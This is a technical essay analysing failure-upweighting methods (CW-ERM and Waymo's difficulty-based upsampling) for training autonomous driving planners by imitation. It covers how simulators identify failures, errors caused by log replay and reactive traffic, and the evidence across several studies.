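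The apparent benefit of CW-ERM therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Front collisions fell from 67 with the unperturbed policy to 9 with both perturbation and CW-ERM, an 87% reduction, but perturbation accounts for 53 of the 58 collisions removed. Kumar and colleagues include the stronger, perturbed baseline, which shows that CW-ERM had only 14 collisions left to prevent. Those 14 may be the hardest to prevent, which would put CW-ERM at some disadvantage.

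Perturbation probably works better because it adds off-centre states, which are scarce in the training data. If the developer shifts the car's recorded position 30 centimetres to the left and keeps the human's path as the target, the policy gets an example of steering back, which extra copies of the original scene can't provide.

Work on the nuPlan benchmark suggests that this step matters. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) finds that data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of recordings, significantly affects how well cloned planners drive. It also reports that the original human path remains a reliable training target after the car's state has shifted. Developers can therefore keep using the recorded path instead of asking a human how to recover from each shifted state.

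In the same experiments, planners also learned shortcuts from the car's past motion and current speed, and a planner that received only the car's current position drove better in closed loop. Adding CW-ERM to a planner with such a shortcut could produce a gain that would disappear once someone fixed the inputs. The nuPlan experiments did not include CW-ERM, so they cannot show whether that happened in 2022.

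### How much extra weight helped

In Kumar and colleagues' published curve, side collisions on the validation scenes were lowest at w = 50 and rose at higher values. This pattern is plausible, because extra copies of the failed scenes give the policy more practice on them but less on everything else.

The position of the turn is less certain. If side collisions were about as common in the 60 validation hours as in the test hours, each point on the curve would rest on roughly 50 collisions, a count that typically varies by about seven between samples of scenes. Using the same validation scenes for every point removes some of that variation, but each point also requires its own training run, which adds variation. The best value could easily lie some way above or below 50.

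The curve is hard to apply elsewhere without knowing the size of the error set, but we can estimate that size roughly from the test results. The training data contains about 54,000 twelve-second scenes, three times as much driving as the test data. If the identification policy failed on the training scenes at the same rate as the perturbed baseline failed on the test scenes, the error set would contain about 42 scenes for front collisions and 165 for side collisions. The following table shows the effect w = 50 would have at those sizes.

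| Error set | Estimated scenes | Share of training scenes before copying | Share after copying, w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front collisions | 42 | 0.08% | 3.7% |
| Side collisions | 165 | 0.3% | 13% |

These figures are probably too low, because the identification policy stopped training early and likely failed more often than the finished baseline. If it had as many front collisions as the unperturbed policy, its error set would contain about 200 scenes, and their share at w = 50 would be 16%. Even that is far below the 72 to 85% that misclassified examples reached in two of the Just Train Twice experiments.

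On these estimates, CW-ERM changed the mix of training data only modestly, and most of it was still ordinary driving. This may be one reason the measured effects were small. Longer training is also unlikely to explain the gains, since the copies would have lengthened each epoch by about 4% for front collisions and 15% for side collisions.

It is less clear why more copies would do harm while ordinary scenes still dominate. The policy may have trained too often on too few situations, since with w = 50 and 40 epochs it sees each failed scene 2,000 times. It could fit details of those recordings, such as one driver's unusually late braking, without learning to handle similar scenes. The increase beyond w = 50 could also be noise.

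### The closest later test

The later experiment most similar to CW-ERM is a comparison in *World Engine* (2026), which used nuPlan recordings. It mainly tested training in reconstructed and altered scenes, but one comparison run trained on the original recordings of failed scenes.

The base model was an end-to-end planner, which takes camera images as input and outputs a path. The developers trained it on about 52,000 scenes, then had it plan a path from the start of each one and executed the path in a simple simulator with log replay. They counted a scene as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. There were 5,340 failures, about one in ten scenes.

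For the comparison run, the developers continued training the base model on the failed scenes, with the human's driving as the target. They tested all models on 288 other scenes chosen as likely to cause failures. Each test lasted four seconds, and other vehicles reacted according to a car-following rule. A test counted as a success if the car neither collided nor left the road.

| Training after the base model | Open-loop score, difficult scenes | Closed-loop success | Closed-loop score |
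|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1 | 73.7% | 61.0 |
| Copying the human in failed scenes | 52.6 | 74.5% | 61.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on failed scenes | 59.2 | 73.4% | 62.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on common scenes | 49.4 | 69.6% | 60.2 |
| Full World Engine method | 59.8 | 88.9% | 70.1 |

The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine safety, progress and comfort. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for those qualities and for staying close to its earlier behaviour.

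Copying the human in failed scenes raised the success rate by less than one percentage point, or about two scenes in 288. With a test set this small, each success rate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The open-loop score rose by more than five points. The model had become better at planning from recorded states in difficult scenes, but this did little for its driving. The open-loop score for common scenes did not fall, but rose from 85.6 to 87.5.

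The two runs that used reinforcement learning on recordings are a better test of whether selecting failures helps. One trained on failed scenes and the other on common ones. Training on failed scenes led to a success rate nearly four points higher and a closed-loop score 2.6 points higher. However, the difference in success is about eleven scenes, which could be due to chance, and the run on failed scenes did no better than the base model. At most, the comparison suggests that failed scenes are a better choice than common ones for further training on recordings.

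The full method, in which the model drove through the rebuilt and altered scenes while training on rewards, made a much larger difference. Its success rate was 15 points higher than the base model's, a difference of about 44 scenes. That gain comes from the whole combination, so it can't be used to estimate what CW-ERM would achieve.

World Engine's comparison differs from CW-ERM's, so its weak result does not refute the 2022 findings. World Engine looked for failures by having the model plan once per scene, whereas CW-ERM's identification policy drives through the whole scene and can react to its own errors. CW-ERM also trains a new policy on all scenes instead of fine-tuning an existing one on failures. The planners, their inputs and their test scenes differ too. Still, both studies found only small closed-loop gains from giving failed recordings more influence, and either gain could be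 due to chance.

Other recent work still searches for failures but no longer relies on the recordings alone. *RefineDrive* (2026) ran a trained driving model's plans for its training scenes through NAVSIM's simulator and listed those that led to at-fault collisions or left the drivable area. The model then trained on corrected versions of those failures, followed by reinforcement learning. The aim was to avoid repeatedly imitating expert behaviour the model had already mastered, which can happen when recordings are duplicated. SimScale, described by Luo and colleagues, alters the car's path in reconstructed scenes and supplies a computed path for it to follow from each new state. Waymo researchers have tested a method more similar to CW-ERM, giving more weight to scenes that a separate model predicts will be difficult, but that is not a replication of CW-ERM either.

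## What must the simulator get right?

If the simulator is wrong about whether the policy fails in a scene, CW-ERM either upweights a scene that does not need it or fails to upweight one that does.

### What developers need

The procedure requires a simulator that can start from every training scene, metrics that flag real failures, and enough computing power to drive through the whole training set once. It does not require an expert on call or gradients through the simulator, which Kumar and colleagues note take a lot of memory to compute. It also does not require a reward function, which would have to rate every moment of driving.

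The simulator must produce the inputs that the policy uses. Kumar and colleagues' planner received lanes and road users as sets of coordinates, so the simulator only had to move shapes around a map. For a policy that drives from camera images, the simulator must generate new images at every step, from wherever the policy has steered the car.

Simulating a data set like the one from 2022 takes a modest amount of computing. The traffic model by Hwang and colleagues simulates all road users in a scene 3.8 times faster than real time on one graphics processor (GPU). At that speed, 180 hours of training scenes would take about 47 GPU-hours, not counting the policy's own calculations. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) at Waymo trained on more than 14,000 hours, which would take about 3,700 GPU-hours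 to simulate, or a day and a half on 100 GPUs. They considered it infeasible to roll out a data set that large repeatedly during training, but CW-ERM needs only one pass.

Rendering camera images takes more compute. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 3,907 rollouts, most of them with rendered camera images, to train a camera-based policy. Rollouts and training together took about 36 GPU-hours. At that rate, 54,000 rollouts would take at most about 500 GPU-hours.

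### False failures

Suppose the recorded human drives at 10 metres per second, with another car 10 metres behind at the same speed. In the rollout, the policy drives at 9 metres per second. Under log replay, the car behind follows its recording, so the gap shrinks by a metre every second and the two cars collide after ten seconds. A real driver would have slowed down. The scene enters the error set as a collision, even though the policy was only a little slow.

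Kumar and colleagues blame such false failures for the trouble they report with error sets that include rear collisions. The copied scenes still show good human driving, so they don't teach the policy anything wrong, but they take weight away from real failures. The earlier example had 1,000 scenes, 40 real failures and w = 20. If log replay also marks 40 other scenes as failures, the real failures' share of the second training set falls from 45% to 32%, and ordinary driving with a car close behind makes up another 32%. The human kept up speed in those scenes, so the copies could also make the policy less likely to slow down when it should.

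Log replay can also cause problems when the policy gets ahead of the human. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* describes objects suddenly appearing in front of a planner that has advanced faster than the recording. Gao, Liu and colleagues examined 35 front collisions for which they knew when the human had passed the same point. In 31, the policy was ahead of the human, typically by two seconds. Some of these may be real failures to give way, but in others the driver of the replayed vehicle might have braked in reality.

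Many simulators count only collisions that are the policy's fault. Ignoring all hits from behind is a crude way to do this, because a policy can cause one by braking for no reason or by pulling out in front of faster traffic. A better rule has to consider what each car did before the impact.

The simulator's controller, which turns a planned path into steering and braking, can cause failures too. When Gao, Liu and colleagues passed their policy's plans directly to the controller, the car spun in 32 of 433 test scenes. The plans sometimes required more braking than the car could deliver, and the controller responded by steering. With the same policy and an extra layer that set a feasible speed, the car never spun. An error set collected without that layer would have mixed these spins with the policy's poor decisions in traffic.

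Developers can catch some faulty scenes by replaying the human's drive and scoring it as they would a policy's. *Dash2Sim* (2026) uses this check on scenes built from dashcam videos, and 2,201 of them scored above 90 out of 100. The check would also reveal map problems. In recordings that *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used as a reference, 4.4% of vehicles left the mapped drivable area, so a rule against leaving the road would flag some ordinary human driving. But the check cannot catch the false rear collision above, because that happens only when the policy drives more slowly than the human did.

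### Missed failures

A bad manoeuvre can also go undetected because the recorded traffic happens to miss the car. Suppose the policy enters a junction without giving way, and the recorded cross traffic arrives two seconds later. There is no collision, so the scene gets a single copy. If the other driver had set out two seconds earlier, the same manoeuvre would have put the scene in the error set.

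Some failures go undetected because no metric measures them. The scoring program in the 2026 AlpaSim challenge, a competition for camera-based driving policies organised by NVIDIA, did not check traffic lights, so a policy could run a red light without penalty as long as it hit nothing. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *AXE* that their own entry may run red lights, because its training labels did not include the state of the light.

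A simulator's scoring can also fail to flag near misses. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, sent driving models through narrowing gaps in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. In one set of tests, three of the models made 42 passes without contact, but in 15 of those passes the car cleared a barrier by less than 13 centimetres, the allowance for a wing mirror. These runs still scored 86 to 97 out of 100. A developer can count near misses as failures, as Bronstein and colleagues did when labelling scenes as difficult.

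A rule that covers only collisions also overlooks cars that stall or block traffic. Wang and colleagues found that, across eight driving models, NAVSIM's collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop score on another benchmark, while its score for progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83. Nearly all the models had close to the maximum collision score, so that score did little to distinguish them.

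Occasionally missing a failure probably does little harm, because the scene still appears once in the training set and similar scenes may still enter the error set. Lacking a metric does more harm, because the simulator then misses every failure that only that metric would catch. If it ignores traffic lights, for example, a scene where the policy runs a red light without hitting anything gets no extra weight for that failure.

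### Does reactive traffic change the answer?

The usual alternative to log replay is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following rule that nuPlan uses for its reactive traffic. It sets each car's acceleration to

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left(1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the distance to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ a safety margin. The developer also chooses the acceleration limit $a$ and the exponent $\delta$. Take the car 10 metres behind the slow policy, with $v$ = 10, $v_0$ = 15, $s^*$ = 12, $a$ = 1 and $\delta$ = 4. The formula gives 1 − 0.20 − 1.44 = −0.64, so the car slows by 0.64 metres per second every second, and the false collision disappears.

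IDM cars stay in the centre of their lane and respond only to the vehicle ahead. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* calls them unrealistically passive and replayed cars excessively aggressive. In its experiments, a replay of the human's own drive scored 94 out of 100 among replayed cars but 80 among IDM cars. The human's path was the same in both tests, so the drop came from the simulated traffic, which a replayed human cannot respond to.

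A policy's score also depends on how the simulator controls other traffic. In *CaRL* (2025), a planner trained by imitation scored 90 with replayed traffic and 83 with IDM traffic. The difference could mean that log replay hid real weaknesses or that IDM cars created false ones.

Learned traffic models, which train on recorded driving, should behave more like people. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests planners with one such model, SMART, as well as with replayed and IDM traffic. Peng and colleagues found that the same planner collided in 1.53% of cases with replayed cars, 2.33% with IDM cars and 1.45% with their own learned model. The totals for replayed and learned traffic are almost equal, but the two could still produce different error sets, because learned traffic could remove some false rear collisions and expose about as many failures that log replay had missed.

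Bronstein and colleagues tested whether upsampling still helps when other vehicles react to the policy. They trained a baseline policy on a random tenth of the data and an upsampled policy on the same amount, with scenes drawn more often if a separate model had rated them difficult. They combined behavior cloning with an adversarial method for training. In the interactive test, another learned policy controlled some of the other vehicles, and they kept only scenes with at least eight vehicles that it could control. The table shows averages over ten training runs.

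| | Replayed traffic, baseline | Replayed traffic, upsampled | Interactive traffic, baseline | Interactive traffic, upsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 3.28% | 3.07% | 3.05% | 2.13% |
| Collision | 1.50% | 1.17% | 1.47% | 1.16% |
| Left the road | 0.67% | 0.75% | 0.67% | 0.29% |
| Left the planned route | 1.34% | 1.35% | 1.03% | 0.78% |
| Progress relative to the human | 81.1% | 80.7% | 84.6% | 75.5% |

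Upsampling reduced collisions by 22% in replayed traffic and 21% in interactive traffic, so this benefit does not seem to be a product of log replay. Overall failures fell much more with interactive traffic, but mostly because the upsampled policy left the road or its route less often. It also made less progress in interactive traffic, which gave it fewer chances to fail. Bronstein and colleagues could not explain the difference in progress.

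The two halves of the table come from different test sets. Requiring eight controllable vehicles produced a more crowded set, with 26% of its scenes from the most difficult tenth. The fall from 3.07% to 2.13% therefore does not isolate the effect of interactive traffic. Measuring that effect would require running the same scenes with both kinds of traffic. The experiment also tested only finished policies, so it does not show whether interactive traffic would have changed which scenes were upsampled.

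Traffic models have improved since then, but only slightly on the standard benchmark, Waymo's Sim Agents test. Hwang and colleagues' model leads with a realism score of 0.788, compared with 0.781 for SMART, from 2024. The test compares simulated traffic with the one future that was recorded. To identify failures, developers need to know how other drivers would react when the policy does something the human did not, such as stopping in the middle of a junction. The recording doesn't show those reactions, so a high realism score is only indirect evidence that a simulator gets them right.

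### One rollout or several?

A scene can also enter the error set by chance. Some policies choose randomly among likely actions, as learned traffic models usually do, and simulators can add their own randomness. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics calculations diverged. That noise would not change whether the scene counts as a collision, but it could change any metric that depends on what happens next. The same researchers found that another simulator, Isaac Sim, repeated its runs exactly.

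Suppose the policy fails in one out of five rollouts of a scene on average. With a single rollout, the scene has a 20% chance of entering the error set. If the developer runs five and counts the scene as failed when any of them fails, the chance is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The developer could instead use the share of rollouts that failed, $\hat{p}$, and give the scene $1 + (w - 1)\hat{p}$ copies. If that is not a whole number, the developer can weight the scene's loss by it instead. The table compares the rules for w = 20.

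| True failure rate | Chance of entry, one rollout | Chance of entry, any failure in five | Average copies, any failure in five | Average copies, graded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 13.8 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 60% | 99% | 19.8 | 12.4 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 | 20 |

The any-failure rule gives a scene that fails 60% of the time almost as many copies as one that always fails. Setting the number of copies by the fraction of rollouts that fail distinguishes the two. With a single rollout, a scene that fails 20% of the time still gets 4.8 copies on average, but in any one experiment it gets either 1 or 20. Grading five rollouts reduces the standard deviation from 7.6 copies to 3.4 but takes five times as much simulation.

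Repeating rollouts may not be worthwhile for common situations. If the policy fails 20% of the time in each of 1,000 similar scenes, one rollout per scene flags about 200 of them. Those 200 can probably represent the rest, as similar pictures did for one another in the Just Train Twice experiments. Repeated rollouts should help more with rare situations that appear in only one or two recordings. They don't correct a simulator's systematic errors, so a scene with a false rear collision in every rollout still gets the full 20 copies.

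### Scenes rebuilt from sensor recordings

Simulators can now produce realistic camera images for a policy that leaves the recorded path. *OpenLongTail* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's AlpaSim does this. AlpaSim turns a driving log into a three-dimensional reconstruction for rendering images, along with a ground surface and a map for detecting collisions and departures from the road. At each step, it places virtual cameras at the car's current position, renders their views and passes the images to the policy.

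A simulator can render realistic images and still have unrealistic traffic. In the AlpaSim challenge, other road users replayed their recorded movements, so false rear collisions could still occur. Gao, Liu and colleagues point out that if a car stops on time but pulls away late, the replayed car behind runs into it. They tried making their policy stop exactly where the human had stopped and wait just as long, but found no clear improvement.

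The simulator's images can also affect the results. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) sets up a way to measure this by running one policy with the same traffic, physics and starting states, changing only the image generator. A developer could use the same comparison to see how much of an error set depends on the rendering.

Errors in identifying failures can also affect which data developers prepare for training. After training a first model, Lim and colleagues searched a pool of about 10,000 recordings for scenes similar to those where the model had failed or scored poorly, and automatically labelled the recordings they selected. If some of the original failures are false, a search like this adds more scenes that the policy may already handle.

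### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

Simulated failures are an imperfect guide to real ones. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. It cites experiments in which failures found in simulation only partly carried over to a physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system. Only 61 of the 235 studies reported more than one type of measurement, such as both image quality and driving behaviour, so it is often unclear whether a more realistic image or vehicle model would change which tests a policy fails.

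The simulator's images can determine whether a driving model completes a route. *Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) tested a camera-based steering model on a 450-metre residential street in Munich, with the speed fixed at 20 kilometres per hour. The model completed all three runs in the real car. In a CARLA copy of the street with ordinary computer graphics, it failed all three, each time within the first quarter of the route. When the researchers replaced those graphics with images reconstructed from the real recording, it completed all three.

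In this case, ordinary graphics would have added a scene to the error set even though the policy could handle it on the road. Even in the reconstructed version, the car spent 67% of its simulated drive outside the corridor that the real runs stayed in, typically by about half a metre. The experiment covers one street with only parked cars. Because the real car never failed, the experiment cannot show whether the reconstruction would reveal a real failure.

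Vehicle motion is another source of error, especially in extreme manoeuvres. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated stunt driving with tests on a real car. The simulated car rotated at up to 208 degrees per second and the real one at up to 40, partly because the real tests were slower. Peak sideways acceleration in simulation was between 3.5 and 11 times the real value, but body roll was only about a tenth of the real value. Measurements of the path's geometry transferred directly to the real car, while rotation rates had to be adjusted for speed. This suggests that a rule such as "more than four metres from the recorded path" is more reliable than one based on acceleration, although ordinary driving is much easier to model than stunts. A collision rule needs correct timing as well as a correct path, because two cars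 collide only if they reach the same place at the same time.

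## Does every policy need its own list of failures?

CW-ERM takes its error set from the failures of one identification policy. If developers later change the network or its inputs, that set may no longer match the new policy's weaknesses, and making a new one means simulating the whole training set again. They could skip this step if the same scenes were difficult for most planners. Bronstein and colleagues tested that idea at Waymo in 2022. They used other planners' failures in simulation to predict each scene's difficulty, then chose training data for a new policy without first simulating that policy.

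### Predicting difficulty from other planners' failures

Self-driving companies routinely test new planners on recorded scenes in simulation, so Waymo already had simulated collisions and near-misses from several planners in different areas. People reviewed and labelled the simulations, and Bronstein and colleagues counted only events the planner was responsible for. This should remove many of the false failures that log replay produces.

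To describe each scene compactly, Bronstein and colleagues first drew two pictures of it from above, one showing the recorded car's path and the other showing the road layout and the movements of other road users. A neural network converted each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. They trained the network, without failure labels, to recognise whether a pair of pictures came from the same scene. To do this, the network has to capture how a car's path relates to its surroundings. For example, a path that stops short of a junction fits a picture with crossing traffic better than one of an empty road.

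A second, smaller network then converted the embedding into a difficulty score between 0 and 1. It trained on 5,600 scenes in which a planner had caused a collision or near-miss and 80,000 in which none had. The network had no information about which planner was driving, so its score reflects what tended to go wrong across planners.

The score is higher than the probability of a crash because Bronstein and colleagues discarded most of the uneventful scenes. Suppose a type of scene leads to a failure in one simulation out of 1,000, and the developer keeps only one in 100 of the uneventful simulations. The network will then learn a score of about 0.09 for such scenes, roughly 90 times the true rate. The scores are still useful for ranking scenes, and scoring a new scene takes much less computation than simulating it.

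### From scores to training data

The new policy's training data was more than five million ten-second scenes, all recorded at least six months after the data used for the difficulty model. In a random sample, about half the scenes had no other moving road users, and in another quarter the other moving road users may have been too far away to matter.

Bronstein and colleagues sorted the scenes by score into ten buckets of equal size. They could then change how often training drew from each bucket, which was much easier than drawing individual scenes from a data set too large for memory. The average score was 0.013 in the easiest bucket and 0.573 in the hardest. They tried three ways of favouring difficult scenes:

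- Train only on the hardest bucket.
- Weight each bucket by the range of scores it covers, so that training draws about evenly from the whole scale of scores. The hardest bucket then supplies 57% of the samples and the easiest 2%.
- Start with equal weights and move gradually towards weights proportional to each bucket's average score.

The gradual schedule sets the weight of bucket $k$ at training step $t$ to

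$$q_k(t) = (1 - m_k)\,\alpha^t + m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the bucket's average score and $\alpha$ = 0.999975. Dividing each weight by the sum of all ten gives the sampling probabilities. At the start, every bucket supplies 10% of the samples. After 100,000 steps, the hardest bucket supplies 26% and the easiest 4%, and after 200,000 steps, when training ends, the shares are 35% and 1%.

The policy learned partly by BC and partly by driving in simulation. Bronstein and colleagues trained each version ten times from different random seeds and tested it on 20,000 other scenes, with 16 rollouts per scene. A failure was a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route. The table shows averages over the training runs.

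| Training data | Collision | Any failure | Progress relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Even over the range of scores | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual schedule | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |
| Hardest and easiest tenths | 1.28% | 2.94% | 80.0% |
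| Hardest 1% | 1.39% | 3.66% | 79.4% |

Discarding a random 90% of the data made no clear difference, so the extra ordinary driving added little. Training on only the easiest 10% nearly tripled collisions. All three ways of favouring difficult scenes reduced collisions by 14 to 20% compared with training on all the data.

This is better evidence than the single training runs behind CW-ERM, but it is not overwhelming. Training on the hardest tenth of scenes instead of all of them reduced collisions by about 1.8 times the standard error of the difference, and the gradual schedule reduced them by about 2.1 times. For overall failures, the corresponding figures are 1.0 and 1.8. The reduction in collisions is more convincing than any single comparison suggests, because it appeared in all three versions and also held when some of the other vehicles reacted to the policy.

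### Too many difficult scenes

Training on only the hardest 1% of scenes produced more failures overall than training on everything. The policy collided slightly less often, but it left the road in 0.99% of rollouts instead of 0.73% and left its route in 1.53% instead of 1.38%. It also trained on only about 50,000 scenes, a tenth as many as most of the other versions, so either the extreme difficulty of the scenes or the smaller amount of data could explain the result. Training another version on a random 1% would have helped to separate the two effects.

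Even the less extreme versions involved a tradeoff. When Bronstein and colleagues divided the test scenes by difficulty, the policies trained on the hardest tenth or evenly over the range of scores had far fewer collisions in difficult scenes than a policy trained on a random tenth. In easier scenes they did no better than that policy, and sometimes worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route. The gradual schedule improved less in the most difficult scenes but did not get worse in the easy ones. Adding the easiest tenth back to the hardest had a similar effect, although that version used twice as much data.

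CW-ERM keeps at least one copy of every scene, which partly protects against this problem, but it puts its extra weight on few scenes, perhaps 40 to 200 for front collisions in the 2022 experiment. Waymo's hardest tenth contained about 500,000 different scenes, so the policy could train on many difficult situations with much less repetition.

Variety also mattered in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, a reinforcement learning study by Zhang, Guo and colleagues from the same year. Simulated scenarios built around particular interactions, such as another car cutting in, taught a policy more than ordinary traffic did, but policies trained on fewer variations of those scenarios drove less safely. This suggests that developers may be able to choose some useful training situations without listing any policy's failures, as long as they vary the situations enough.

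### Where the gain comes from

Sampling difficult scenes more often might help for two reasons. It could make training more efficient by spending fewer steps on scenes the policy already handles, without changing the training objective. Or it could change the objective, trading slightly worse driving in easy scenes for better driving in difficult ones.

Another of Bronstein and colleagues' experiments helps to distinguish these explanations. Every 1,000 steps, they reset the sampling probability of each bucket according to the policy's own recent loss there:

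$$q_i = \frac{e^{\gamma \bar{L}_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \bar{L}_j}}$$

Here $\bar{L}_i$ is the average loss in bucket $i$, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly sampling favours buckets with a high loss. They could then cancel the effect on the goal by multiplying the loss of each sample by

$$w_i^{\beta}, \qquad \text{where} \quad w_i = \frac{1}{10\,q_i}$$

Setting $\beta$ = 1 applies the full importance correction and $\beta$ = 0 applies none. If a bucket appears five times as often as it naturally would, the full correction divides its losses by five, so the expected loss is the same as with equal sampling.

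| Correction | Collision, mild sampling ($\gamma$ = 0.1) | Any failure, mild sampling | Collision, strong sampling ($\gamma$ = 1) | Any failure, strong sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32% | 2.99% | 1.06% | 2.88% |
| Half ($\beta$ = 0.5) | 1.39% | 3.15% | 1.47% | 3.36% |
| Full | 1.63% | 3.28% | 1.99% | 3.93% |

The benefit disappeared after the correction, which suggests that the policy improved because difficult scenes counted for more in its goal. A benefit from more efficient training towards the original goal should have survived the correction. CW-ERM changes the goal in the same way, since it never corrects for its extra copies.

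With strong sampling, full correction produced more collisions than training on a random tenth, which had a rate of 1.50%. The likely cause is noise rather than a change of goal, because both versions have the same expected loss. With strong sampling, at least 75% of samples soon came from the hardest bucket. If the other nine buckets shared the remaining 25% equally, full correction would give each sample from the hardest bucket a weight of 0.13 and every other sample a weight of 3.6. By the earlier formula for effective sample size, 100 such samples are worth about 31 equally weighted ones. This is consistent with An and colleagues' finding that resampling works better than reweighting.

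The mild setting is therefore the cleaner test, because its sampling stayed close to equal and its weights close to 1. The overall failure rate was 3.28% with full correction, the same as for the random tenth, and 2.99% without correction. This difference is small, but it is in the same direction as the larger one under strong sampling.

Bronstein and colleagues also tried versions in which the loss weights could differ from full correction by a chosen amount. One had a failure rate of 2.83%, the lowest of all, while other settings of the same method ranged from 3.02% to 5.14%. They tried 15 adaptive versions in total, so luck probably contributed to the best result.

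The new policy's own loss put the buckets in the same order as the score learned from other planners, which is some evidence that they share difficulties. But the buckets were built from that score, so the experiment could not show which individual scenes were difficult only for the new policy.

### Does it work for pure behaviour cloning?

*Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues, 2022) describes the kind of policy Waymo used. During training, the policy drives through simulated scenes while a second network learns to distinguish the states the policy reaches from those the human reached. The policy learns to make its states harder to distinguish. This method, called adversarial imitation, addresses covariate shift directly because the policy trains on states that its own errors produce. In the paper's tests, a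 policy trained only by BC collided in 4.60% of scenes, compared with 0.77% for one trained with both BC and adversarial imitation.

Upweighting a difficult scene therefore helps such a policy more than it would help a policy in CW-ERM. The policy gets more practice driving through the scene, including from positions the human never reached, whereas a cloned policy only trains on the human's drive again.

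In another Waymo study, *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) applied the difficulty score to pure BC. They trained cloned and adversarial policies on all scenes, the hardest 10% or the hardest 1%. The table shows how often each policy collided or left the road, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | BC, all test scenes | BC, hardest 1% of test scenes | Adversarial, all test scenes | Adversarial, hardest 1% of test scenes |
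|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 4.35% | 9.74% | 2.48% | 7.28% |
| Hardest tenth | 3.64% | 5.79% | 2.45% | 4.21% |
| Hardest 1% | 6.85% | 7.66% | 3.79% | 4.24% |

Lu and colleagues trained a cloned policy on only the tenth of scenes predicted to be hardest, which cut its failures by 16% overall and by 41% in the most difficult scenes. The overall drop of 0.71 points is more than twice the typical spread between training runs, about 0.3 points. This is the clearest sign so far that choosing difficult scenes can improve a policy trained by BC alone, but the method differs from CW-ERM, which selects scenes where the policy actually failed and keeps the others in training.

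The hardest tenth, the hardest 1% and the difficult test scenes all came from a different recording period than the full training set, so some of the improvement in difficult scenes could come from training and testing on the same period. The overall result does not have this problem, because its test scenes came from the same collection as the full training set, which if anything favoured the policy trained on that full set.

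Training on the hardest 1% hurt the cloned policy most. Lu and colleagues explain that a policy needs a lot of data to learn good driving by imitation. When they added a reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, a policy trained on the hardest 1% failed about as often as one trained on everything (3.38% against 3.35%). But it covered 75% of the human's distance, compared with 95% for the policy trained on everything, so driving less far may account for part of its safety.

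### How much difficulty do planners share?

A score learned from older planners can become outdated, because later planners may have solved some of the problems it flags and may have new weaknesses that the older ones lacked. The score also depends on what the embedding contains. Waymo's pictures showed roads and movements but not camera images, so a scene made difficult by low sun would look ordinary. The hardest tenth of the data is also a very broad selection. Even if it contained every failure of the policy trained on all scenes, that policy would still handle two-thirds of the scenes there.

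The nuPlan benchmark can be used to test how far difficulty carries over from one planner to others. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* describes a set of difficult test scenes, chosen by running a rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type in which it did worst. Peng and colleagues later tested several planners on these scenes and on randomly chosen ones, using a learned model to simulate traffic that reacts to the planner.

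| Planner | Random scenes | Scenes difficult for PDM-Closed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 90.6 | 67.3 | 23.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid (PDM-Closed with a learned addition) | 90.5 | 67.4 | 23.0 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 88.5 | 75.7 | 12.8 |
| PlanTF | 85.0 | 73.4 | 11.6 |
| RasterModel | 66.3 | 51.1 | 15.2 |
| UrbanDriver | 66.2 | 55.7 | 10.5 |
| GC-PGP | 59.8 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 94.3 | 85.9 | 8.4 |

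The learned planners lost 10 to 15 points in scenes selected because PDM-Closed failed in them, roughly half of what PDM-Closed lost. Much of the difficulty was evidently common to all the planners, and even the human's drive scored lower. But a large part was specific to PDM-Closed and its close relative. These two led on random scenes but fell behind Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF on the difficult ones.

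Sometimes planners have few failures in common. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025) compares eight planners in the CARLA simulator. In scenarios where the car has to leave a parking space, four planners scored 100, a fifth scored 88.5, and the other three scored below 2. A list built from those three planners' failures would give a lot of weight to parking exits, where four of the others already have perfect scores.

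The strongest evidence for separate lists comes from estimates of how useful each example is for training. *PAD* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of the same 208,413 synthetic driving examples for three planners of different designs. The rankings barely agreed, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.11. Only 25 to 27% of the examples in one planner's top quarter were also in another's, and chance alone would give 25%.

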